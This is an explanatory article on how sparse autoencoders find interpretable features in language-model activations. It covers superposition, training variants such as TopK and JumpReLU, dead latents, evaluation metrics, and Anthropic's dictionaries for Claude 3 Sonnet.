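# Finding features in every layer of a language model with sparse autoencoders

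## What are features, layers and dictionaries in a language model?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a combination of a few items from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each item stands for something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script, legal terms or the Golden Gate Bridge. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts compute its answers. Its use on language models grew quickly after two papers in the autumn of 2023. The best-known results on large models since then come from a single layer of the network, and whether one layer is enough depends on how a language model is built.

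### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer one, or a punctuation mark. The model first looks up each token's embedding, a long list of numbers, in a table. Such a list is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. Every later stage of the computation produces more vectors, called activation vectors or activations. These change with the text, whereas the model's weights stay fixed once training ends.

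Nearly all modern language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer has several heads that work in parallel, each copying some information from earlier tokens to the current one. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) sublayer works on one token at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, often one that turns negative values into zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the neurons.

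The attention and MLP sublayers each add their output to a token's vector instead of overwriting it. In *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) write the update as hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ, where hₗ₋₁ and hₗ are the token's vectors before and after layer l, aₗ is the attention output and fₗ is the MLP output. This running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns it into a probability for every possible next token. Researchers studying a layer usually read its attention output, its MLP output or the residual stream.

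*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a channel through which all layers communicate and which does no processing of its own. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, but many more neurons than that use it. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At that ratio, halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 neurons per dimension have already written to the stream and another 100 per dimension have yet to read from it.

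### Why single neurons respond to unrelated things

Neurons seem like natural units to study, and some have a clear meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points to neurons in an image classifier that clearly detect curves. Such clear cases seem to be rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and an observer learns very little about the text from knowing that it fired. The residual stream is even harder to interpret this way because it has no neurons. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and get an identical model, so there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to mean anything.

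Polysemantic neurons arise partly because they can lower a network's loss. Bricken and colleagues show this with a small calculation. Suppose a network has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common situations A, B, C and D, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network gets A right and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training reduces loss, so it favours the neuron that fires for both. The group had spent a good deal of time trying to build models whose neurons each respond to one thing, and it gave up on that approach largely for this reason.

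The explanation that matters most for sparse autoencoders, however, is a shortage of room, and it takes two hypotheses to state.

### Features as directions

A feature is a concept or property that the model represents. Rai and colleagues give the example of the token "dog", from which a model may extract "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". This definition is loose, and in *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues tentatively settled on properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They also considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but that would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". Restricting the term to properties humans understand would exclude any that a model has learned but people have not discovered.

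The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a network represents each feature as a direction in its activation space. The further the activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present, and when several features are present, their vectors add. The classic evidence is arithmetic on word embeddings, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The hypothesis is also plausible because a layer starts with a matrix multiplication, which lets a neuron pick out a feature in one step if the feature lies along a line. It remains a hypothesis, and Bricken and colleagues concede that their one-layer model is an unusually favorable test case, because the MLP's effect on the output in that model is itself close to linear.

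In a space of n dimensions, at most n directions can all be perpendicular to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more than n features by representing them as directions that are only nearly perpendicular. If we allow a fixed small deviation from 90 degrees, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with n.

Five arrows on a sheet of paper can show how this works and when it fails. The arrows have length 1 and start from the same point, evenly spaced so that their tips form a pentagon. Each arrow represents a feature, and the feature's reading is how far the current activation extends along its arrow. When only the first feature is on, its reading is 1, its two neighbours have readings of 0.31, and the two arrows on the far side have readings of −0.81. The false readings are called interference, and a neuron that ignores anything below a third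 removes all of them. When two features that are not neighbours are on, their arrows partly cancel, so each has a reading of only 0.19, while the absent feature between them has a reading of 0.62. The arrangement therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that they seldom occur together. Much of what a language model has to represent is sparse in this sense. For example, Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in the training data of Bricken and colleagues.

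The pentagon comes from an experiment in which Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite arrows, and at 90% it kept all five, as a pentagon. So superposition can arise from ordinary training. These were toy models trained on synthetic data, though, and Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

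### What a sparse autoencoder does

If a language model stores its features this way, each activation vector is a combination of a few directions from a large unknown set. Recovering that set is called dictionary learning, and a sparse autoencoder approximates it with relatively little computation. The autoencoder converts an activation vector into a list of numbers, usually much longer than the vector, with one entry for each of its latents and nearly all entries at zero. It then rebuilds the vector by adding up the active latents' directions, each scaled by how active that latent is. It is trained on millions or billions of activation vectors, with no list of concepts to look for, to rebuild each one accurately using few active latents. The full set of directions is the dictionary, and the number of latents is its width.

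Keeping the latents' total activation low helps bring out the right directions, which accuracy alone would not reveal. On the sheet of paper, two perpendicular arrows already reproduce every point exactly but give no hint that there are five features. With five arrows, each point can be reproduced by infinitely many combinations. For example, the tip of the first arrow is also the sum of its two neighbours, each multiplied by 1.62. That combination has a total activation of 3.24, while the first arrow alone has an activation of 1. A penalty on activation therefore favours using the first arrow alone, and over many data points it pulls the learned arrows into line with the directions along which the data cluster.

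All of this assumes that the features are sparse and linear. An autoencoder will return a dictionary for almost anything, so getting one is no evidence that the model uses it. When Bricken and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a copy of their model with its weights randomly shuffled, they still got latents. Many fired on single tokens, and others fired on seemingly arbitrary subsets of contexts such as code.

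### From the visual cortex to language models

The method comes from the study of vision. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, trained a code on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of the American northwest. They required only that the code preserve the image and use few elements at once. Most of the 192 learned elements were small oriented patterns, each tied to one place and one scale, much like the patterns that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. Principal component analysis, which looks for perpendicular directions of greatest variance, gave patterns that mostly did not resemble those any known cell responds to. A follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), studied codes with more elements than the input has dimensions, which superposition requires.

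In 2023, two groups drew wide attention to sparse autoencoders for language models within weeks of each other. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked mainly on the residual streams of two open models, Pythia-70M (70 million parameters, with a 512-dimensional stream) and Pythia-410M (410 million parameters, with a 1,024-dimensional stream). Their dictionaries had between half and eight times as many latents as the stream has dimensions, or 256 to 4,096 latents for the smaller model.

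To judge the latents in bulk, the researchers had GPT-4 describe each one from text on which it fired, then had GPT-3.5 use the description to predict the latent's activity on other text. Each latent's score was the correlation between its predicted and real activity. Latents scored better on average than single coordinates, random directions or principal components, but their lead shrank in deeper layers. By layer 4 they did about as well as independent component analysis, an older statistical method, and in the last layer they were barely ahead. The autoencoders may work less well there. The researchers also suspect the scoring method contributes, since late features may be easier to explain by their effect on the output than by the text that triggers them. Either way, a result from one layer did not necessarily hold at another, even in a very small model.

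Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, studied about the simplest language model that has an MLP, with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion samples of the activations of the neurons inside the MLP. Most of their analysis concerns one dictionary of 4,096 latents, 168 of which never fired in 100 million examples. Another latent fires on Arabic script. Arabic text accounts for 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Removing it made the model worse at predicting Arabic, and no single neuron served the same function. A second model, trained from a different random initialization, yielded a very similar latent, with a correlation of 0.91.

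That latent was hand-picked as an easy case. For a fairer sample, one author rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which was which, on a scale where the team considered scores above 8 quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not even form a hypothesis about it. The median for latents, which he scored over separate ranges of activity, was 12. The sample was small and the rater had a stake in the result, but the gap is wide, and automated scoring by the language model Claude also rated latents higher than neurons.

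### A latent is not yet a feature

Both papers use "feature" for the units that the autoencoder learns, as do Anthropic's later papers. Cunningham and colleagues do, though, distinguish the "network features" that the model is assumed to contain from the "dictionary features" that training finds. It is clearer to use "feature" only for what the model represents and to call the learned unit a "latent". Whether a given latent matches a feature is then an empirical question.

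Latents often match features poorly. Among the first five latents of one dictionary that Cunningham and colleagues trained on layer 1, one fires on the letter W and words beginning with it, which sounds like a feature. Another fires on the number 5 and, more weakly, on personal names. GPT-4 described a third as "actions performed by a subject or object", but predictions based on that description had a slightly negative correlation with the latent's actual activity. Cunningham and colleagues also found three separate latents for apostrophes, each firing in a different kind of context. These could be three features or one feature split into three, and we can't tell which from the dictionary alone. Bricken and colleagues leave open whether models are made of features in any fundamental sense or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact.

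### One layer out of many

Cunningham and colleagues could train dictionaries throughout a small network because a training run took under an hour on one graphics processor. Larger models require more compute. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, date the move to larger models to 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Early work at that scale mostly used the residual stream at one layer. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used the stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. The stream is smaller than the MLP layer, so working with it takes less compute, and they expected the middle of the network to hold abstract concepts. They also hoped that using the stream, which is a running total of the layers' outputs, would reduce the problem of features that a model spreads over several layers.

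Anthropic did not publish the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, but GPT-3, an older model whose design is public, has 96 layers. With three sites to read in each layer, GPT-3 has 288 sites, and a study of this kind covers one of them.

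## How does a sparse autoencoder learn its dictionary?

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on activations recorded from a language model, which stays fixed throughout. The goal is to rebuild each activation vector from a few latents. Most of the difficulty is in keeping the number of latents small, because the obvious ways of enforcing this either distort the reconstruction or provide no gradient to train on.

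### Collecting and rescaling activations

Researchers first run a large amount of text through the language model and save each token's activation vector at one site, usually leaving out the markers for the start and end of a text. Neighbouring tokens give similar vectors, so researchers shuffle the vectors before training. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) shuffled within buckets of about a million vectors. They guessed that a more thorough shuffle would make little difference but did not check.

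The vectors also need rescaling, because their typical length can differ by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites. Squared error grows with the square of that length, so a sparsity penalty that works well at one site could be too weak to matter at another, or so strong that it switches off nearly every latent. Lieberum and colleagues divide all the vectors from a site by one constant so that their mean squared length is 1. Templeton and colleagues do the same but make the mean squared length equal to the number of dimensions. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, scale every vector separately to length 1, which discards any information in its original length.

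### The encoder and the decoder

An autoencoder with M latents, reading vectors x of n numbers, consists of two equations:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder matrix W_enc has one row for each latent. Multiplying it by x and adding the bias b_enc gives M numbers, the pre-activations, which measure how well x matches each row. The activation function σ then sets most of these to zero, giving f(x), the list of latent activations. The decoder matrix W_dec has one column for each latent, called the latent's direction and written dᵢ for latent i. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's activation, sums the results, and adds a bias b_dec that is the same for every input. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so a dictionary of 32,768 latents needs about 25 million numbers in each matrix.

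This encoder quickly approximates the best combination of latents. No efficient general method is known for finding the best one exactly, though slower search procedures find better combinations from the same dictionary. One argument for keeping the encoder simple is that a language model has no slow search procedure either, so a feature that only such a search could detect would be hard for the model's own layers to use. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) describe this argument in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* but regard it as an open question.

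Training minimises a loss with two parts, averaged over many activation vectors:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first part is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty S on activity, and the coefficient λ sets how much it counts. At each step the computer encodes and decodes a batch of vectors, often 4,096 of them, and works out the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each parameter. It then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. (A transcoder has the same two parts but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input.)

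### The L1 penalty and shrinkage

Ideally S would be the number of active latents, known as the L0 norm of f. But a tiny change in a parameter almost never switches a latent on or off, so this count has no useful gradient for training to follow. The early language-model studies instead used the L1 norm, which is the sum of the activations. They combined it with the ReLU activation function, which sets negative pre-activations to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

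Training can lower the L1 penalty without making the activations sparser. Halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of every direction at 1, while Templeton and colleagues multiplied each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction.

A more serious problem is that L1 makes active latents too weak, an effect known as shrinkage. Take an activation vector x = 2d, where d is a latent's direction and has length 1. If the latent's activation is f, the reconstruction is fd, and the loss is

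(2 − f)² + λf.

The derivative with respect to f is −2(2 − f) + λ, which is zero at f = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the best activation is 1.5, although the true activation is 2. Every true activation above λ/2 is reduced by the same amount, λ/2, so weaker ones lose a larger fraction of their value. True activations of λ/2 or less become zero.

An L0 penalty adds λ to the loss for each active latent, whatever its activation f. The loss with the latent on is (2 − f)² + λ, which is smallest at f = 2. Switching the latent off gives a loss of 4, so it stays on at full strength as long as λ is less than 4.

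Shrinkage also occurs in real dictionaries. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders on the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, one of Google's open models. In the runs where most latents remained in use, the reconstructions had only 77% to 88% of the size that would have minimised the error. Their remedy, the Gated autoencoder, uses one part of the encoder to select which latents are on and another to estimate how strongly, whereas the ReLU encoder does both at once. The L1 penalty applies only to the part that selects the latents. Gated autoencoders needed about half as many active latents as ReLU autoencoders for comparable accuracy, but each training step took up to 50% more computation.

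An easier fix would be to train with L1 and then scale the activations back up. The same researchers tried this, keeping the learned directions fixed, and recovered only a small part of the Gated autoencoder's advantage. In a similar test, Gao and colleagues kept the choice of active latents and recomputed their strengths, which also closed only part of the gap between ReLU and a better method. So L1 probably worsens the learned directions as well as weakening the activations.

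### Why a threshold helps

ReLU has a second weakness, which appears when a dictionary's directions are not perpendicular. Consider a two-dimensional dictionary with three latents, whose directions are the unit vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). For simplicity, suppose the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, with no biases. The activation vector x = (1.2, 1.6) is twice the third direction, so only the third latent should be active, with a value of 2.

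| Latent | Direction | Pre-activation | ReLU | JumpReLU, threshold 1.8 | TopK, K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | (0, 1) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Reconstruction | | | (2.4, 3.2) | (1.2, 1.6) | (1.2, 1.6) |

ReLU activates all three latents, because x has a positive component along each of their directions, and the reconstruction is twice as large as it should be. JumpReLU and TopK both find the right answer here. JumpReLU sets any pre-activation below a threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged, while TopK keeps the K largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero.

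A ReLU encoder could set the first two latents to zero with a bias of −1.6. But the bias would also reduce the third latent to 0.4, and the reconstruction would be (0.24, 0.32), a fifth of the right size. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives this shrinkage as the main reason for using a threshold, which can remove false positives without shrinking the remaining latents.

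Both rules can select the wrong latents. Suppose x = (2, 2), the sum of the first two directions, each at strength 2. The pre-activations are now 2, 2 and 2.8. TopK with K = 1 keeps only the third latent, which is the wrong one, and the threshold of 1.8 keeps all three. A trained autoencoder is better able to avoid such mistakes, since its encoder can differ from its decoder and JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent.

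### TopK and BatchTopK

TopK needs no sparsity penalty because the activation function itself limits the number of active latents. Gao and colleagues could therefore train on squared error alone, which also removes the cause of shrinkage. They could set sparsity directly by choosing K, whereas users of L1 have to try several values of λ and measure the sparsity each one produces. At a given sparsity, TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU did, and the gap grew with the number of latents.

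The main drawback is that every token gets exactly K latents, however much information it carries, which Gao and colleagues call probably suboptimal. Dictionaries also become tied to the K used in training, so allowing many more latents at test time makes the reconstruction worse. This is odd if the extra latents represent things that are actually present.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes the limit of K active latents per token by keeping the n × K largest latent activations across a batch of n activation vectors. The average is still K, but individual tokens can use more or fewer. In one of the paper's dictionaries, some tokens had a single active latent and others had more than 80. The marker at the start of a text, which carries almost no information, used very few.

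A token's latents should not depend on the other tokens in its batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore average the smallest activation kept in each of many batches and use the result as a fixed threshold after training. The autoencoder is then a JumpReLU autoencoder with one threshold shared by all latents.

### JumpReLU and the straight-through estimator

A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold θ for each latent and uses the L0 penalty directly. For almost any single activation vector, raising θ slightly doesn't change the loss, so the gradient with respect to θ is zero, which is the problem L1 was meant to avoid.

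Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues get around this by looking at the average loss over all the data, which does change smoothly. A slightly higher threshold switches the latent off for the few tokens whose pre-activations were just above the old one. For each of these tokens the squared error usually goes up, while the penalty falls by λ. The slope of the average loss is therefore

(average rise in squared error for tokens at the threshold − λ) × (density of tokens at the threshold).

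Training raises the threshold if dropping the latent adds less than λ to the error, and lowers it if dropping the latent adds more. In the earlier case of a single latent, dropping an activation of size θ adds θ² to the error, so the threshold settles at √λ.

This slope has to be estimated from batches, and very few tokens sit exactly at the threshold, so the researchers count those within a narrow window around it. They do this by replacing the true gradient of the step, which is zero almost everywhere, with an artificial one that is nonzero only inside the window. This is called a straight-through estimator. A window that is too narrow gives noisy estimates because it catches few tokens, while one that is too wide gives biased estimates. They found that a width of 0.001 worked well across models and layers once the activations were scaled to a mean squared length of 1. The L0 penalty affects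 only the thresholds, and the rest of the autoencoder learns from squared error alone.

JumpReLU takes less compute to run than TopK because it treats each latent separately, whereas TopK has to sort them. But the user sets λ and only finds out afterwards how many latents are active. *Jumping Ahead* includes a version that penalises the distance from a chosen number of active latents, which mostly solves this.

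Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 131,000 latents at three sites in each of three layers of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. At a given sparsity, JumpReLU was as accurate as TopK or slightly better, and more accurate than Gated. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK beat JumpReLU on GPT-2 small. On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU but did more damage to the model's predictions in two of the three sparsity settings. In both papers, the inventors of a method tested it against the alternatives. The differences among the newer methods are small, and switching from ReLU with L1 to any of them matters more than which one is chosen.

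### Dead latents

A latent that is off for every input is called dead. It gets no gradient from the reconstruction, so ordinary training cannot bring it back. Templeton and colleagues count a latent as dead if it stays off for 10 million tokens. By that standard, about 2% of the latents were dead in their dictionary of 1 million, 35% in the dictionary of 4 million, and 65% in the dictionary of 34 million. Most of the computation used to train the largest dictionary therefore went to latents that do nothing.

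The share of latents that die can also vary widely between similar runs. Two of the ReLU runs that Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues made at layer 20 of Gemma-7B differed only in the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. They had the same width and sparsity penalty, but one ended with 36% of its latents alive and the other with 3%.

Those runs already used resampling, the first widely used remedy for dead latents, which Bricken and colleagues introduced. Resampling periodically pauses training to give the dead latents new starting values. Each time, it disturbs the dictionary's sparsity and accuracy, which makes runs hard to compare.

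Gao and colleagues found two measures that worked better. The first is to initialise the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially responds to its own direction. The second, called AuxK, gives dead latents a training signal. It takes the error left by the active latents, e = x − x̂, and forms a reconstruction ê of that error from the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them. It then adds ‖e − ê‖² to the loss with a small weight, usually 1/32, so dead latents learn to reconstruct what the active ones miss. Without any remedy, up to 90% of latents died in their tests. With both measures, only 7% were dead in a dictionary of 16 million.

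JumpReLU autoencoders had few dead latents on Gemma 2 9B without resampling or AuxK, although they too started with mirrored encoders. AuxK does not always revive every dead latent. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports that sparser TopK dictionaries for a weather-forecasting network took much longer to revive their dead latents, and some never revived them all.

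### Measuring sparsity and accuracy

Three numbers appear in nearly every comparison. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the average squared error divided by the error of a trivial method that always predicts the average activation x̄:

FVU = mean ‖x − x̂‖² / mean ‖x − x̄‖²

A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and one no better than the trivial method scores 1. Delta loss measures how much the language model's prediction loss rises when researchers replace the activations at one site with the dictionary's reconstruction and let the later layers run on it.

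A reconstruction can have a low FVU and still a high delta loss, because a small error can affect something the model needs. Lieberum and colleagues found similar FVU at all three sites but a consistently higher delta loss for the residual stream. Later layers depend on the residual stream for the results of all earlier layers, whereas a single MLP or attention output is usually a small addition to it.

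Older papers often convert delta loss into "loss recovered", a percentage on which 100% means no damage and 0% means as much damage as replacing the activations with zeros. This score can be misleading. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues report that one ReLU dictionary on the residual stream of Gemma-7B scored 97% even though it raised the loss from 2.54 to 3.03, a large increase. A dictionary on the MLP output of the same layer raised the loss only to 2.57 but scored 83%. Zeroing the residual stream raises the loss to 19.6, so almost any dictionary there scores well by comparison. Gao and colleagues prefer to measure the damage by how much training compute a language model with the same worsened loss would have needed.

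Good scores on all of these would not show that the latents are meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could give every possible activation vector its own latent, reaching perfect accuracy with one active latent per token while revealing nothing. They added tests of the latents themselves. One uses 61 sets of examples labelled for properties such as sentiment, and checks whether any single latent can predict the label. Another removes one latent at a time and measures how widely the effects spread over the model's predictions. In dictionaries for GPT-2 small, removing a latent affected the equivalent of 10% to 14% of the possible predictions, compared with 60% for a single coordinate of the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues say that the field has not agreed on a reliable measure of quality.

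### Scoring written explanations

A dictionary can have millions of latents, too many for people to read through, so researchers have a language model write the explanations. They usually score an explanation as Cunningham and colleagues did, by having a language model predict the latent's activity from the explanation and then measuring the correlation between the predicted and real activity.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues applied this test to 1,000 latents from each of 154 dictionaries, using Google's Gemini Flash both to write the explanations and to make the predictions. JumpReLU, TopK and Gated latents had similar average scores, and scores varied far more among latents of the same kind than the averages did between kinds. Latents from an untrained autoencoder with random weights scored much lower but clearly above zero, so a modest positive score proves little. The test was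 also fairly easy, because Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the explanations.

These scores tend to be too high for explanations that are too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" scores well because it covers every case in which the latent fires, even though the latent doesn't fire on most other uses of the word. The explanation has high recall but low precision. Checking precision means testing the explanation on a large amount of text where the latent might have fired but didn't, which takes a lot of compute with a large model. The problem is worse in wider dictionaries because their latents are more specific.

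Templeton and colleagues instead had Claude 3 Opus rate how well an explanation fits the text on which a latent fires, from 0 to 3, with 3 meaning that it cleanly identifies that text. This tests whether the concept is present when the latent fires, but not whether the latent fires whenever the concept is present, so an explanation that is too broad can still score well.

Later work has made scoring more efficient and somewhat stricter. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced five scoring methods that need less compute. One of them changes a latent's activation and scores the explanation on how the model's behaviour changes, which helps with latents that the older methods miss. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaced free prose with a structured notation. The resulting explanations were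 as accurate as ordinary ones, but shorter and more consistent. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses an AI agent to propose rival explanations and write new prompts to test them. On Gemma 2 models, this gave better explanations than a single attempt.

### What human raters found

More accurate reconstruction would be of little use if it made the latents harder to understand. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues therefore asked five people to judge latents from 81 dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, covering JumpReLU, TopK and Gated autoencoders at three layers, three sites and three levels of sparsity. Each rater saw one latent from every dictionary, in random order and without knowing which kind of autoencoder it came from, and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it mostly responded to a single thing. Latents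 from the three kinds of autoencoder received similar ratings.

That makes 405 ratings, or 135 for each kind. With 135 ratings, a share of about one half is uncertain by about eight percentage points in either direction, so the study could only have detected a large difference. An earlier comparison of Gated and ReLU latents, on Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, was also inconclusive. Its results slightly favoured Gated latents but were compatible with no difference.

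TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries contain more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated dictionaries do. These latents tend to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of each dictionary's latents, or fewer than 80 out of 131,000.

### Which variants are in use

Recent papers use several of these methods. In 2025, *The Knowledge Microscope* used JumpReLU with an L0 penalty on MLP activations, and *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* used TopK, which it describes as easier to train than ReLU. The weather study used TopK with AuxK. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) combined BatchTopK with resampling on a network that proposes molecules. In July 2026, *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* trained all its autoencoders with BatchTopK and used a fixed threshold after training.

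None of the five papers trained its main dictionaries with an L1 penalty, though five papers may not represent the whole field. The choice among the newer methods seems to be mostly a matter of convenience. TopK and BatchTopK let the user fix the sparsity in advance, while JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and avoids sorting. Some researchers also add Matryoshka training, in which smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one must also reconstruct the activations on their own.

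## How many of one layer's concepts does a dictionary recover?

Nobody has a list of the features in a language model, so researchers can only estimate what share of them a dictionary has found. They can measure how accurately the dictionary rebuilds each activation vector. They can also pick concepts the model clearly represents, such as the boroughs of London, and look for a latent for each one. Anthropic and OpenAI published the best-known attempts on large models in May and June 2024, and both expected that finding all the features would take far larger dictionaries.

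### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents. All three used ReLU and an L1 penalty. The training text resembled part of Sonnet's pretraining data and included no images or chat-format conversations.

In each dictionary, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations (an FVU of at most 0.35). Shrinkage from the L1 penalty probably accounts for some of the unexplained variance, and Templeton and colleagues believed that shrinkage significantly harmed their dictionaries.

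Dead latents were a bigger problem. So many died in the larger dictionaries that a 32-fold increase in width produced only about an 11-fold increase in live latents. The April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, an informal research bulletin, had reported fewer than 1% dead latents with much the same training recipe, and no trouble at widths of a few million. Those results did not hold for Sonnet, even at a width of 4 million.

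One live latent fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and on pictures of it, although the dictionary was trained only on text. Another fires on errors in computer code, including misspelt variable names and division by zero, but not on misspellings in English prose. When the researchers forced this latent to a high value on correct code, Sonnet produced a false error message. Most latents in a random sample from the smallest dictionary did not closely match any single neuron, as 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers.

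Hand-picked latents like these can't settle how much of the layer a dictionary covers, however.

### Dividing a compute budget

The compute needed to train a dictionary is roughly proportional to its width multiplied by the number of training steps, so the same compute can train a wide dictionary for fewer steps or a narrow one for more. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with many combinations of width and steps and noted which gave the lowest loss for each compute budget. They used each activation vector only once, so more steps also meant more data.

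The lowest loss fell approximately as a power law in compute, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the loss by about the same factor. The best width and number of steps also grew as power laws, with width growing somewhat faster. The researchers used these trends to set the number of steps for the largest dictionary and to narrow the range of learning rates they tried.

The loss in these experiments was the squared error plus five times the L1 penalty. The researchers used it as a proxy for how well people can understand the latents. Dictionaries with a lower loss tended to have more interpretable latents, but Templeton and colleagues had little confidence that this loss was the best quantity to minimise. In an earlier study of a four-layer model, Anthropic had warned that loss might no longer be linked to usefulness at a large enough scale.

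### Looking for concepts by name

To test coverage, Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet a short prompt ending in a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and noted the five most active latents on the last token. Sonnet then explained what each latent fires on, and a human rater decided whether any of the five explanations picked out the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing. A latent explained as "mid-20th century physicists" would not count as a latent for Feynman, but one explained as "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would barely count.

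Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. Yet the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs. The test found no latent for the other 13 or so.

The test can miss features the dictionary has and count features it lacks. It would miss a borough's latent that was only the sixth most active on the prompt, and an explanation that mentions Feynman doesn't prove that the latent fires reliably when he comes up. The researchers could also test only concepts they had thought of, so they couldn't notice missing features that people have no name for.

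The researchers then looked at what determines whether a concept gets a latent, using 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts with an unambiguous one-word name and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. The counts were imperfect because, for example, a search for the element "lead" also finds the verb. Elements that appear often in the text almost always had a latent, and elements that appear rarely or not at all did not.

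In each dictionary, a concept's chance of having a latent passed 50% once the concept's frequency reached slightly below one divided by the number of live latents.

| Width | Dead | Live latents | One over live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

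When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. The researchers speculate that this comes from Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item in a collection is about 1/n as common as the first. If dictionaries learn the most common concepts first, one with ten times as many live latents would then reach concepts about ten times rarer.

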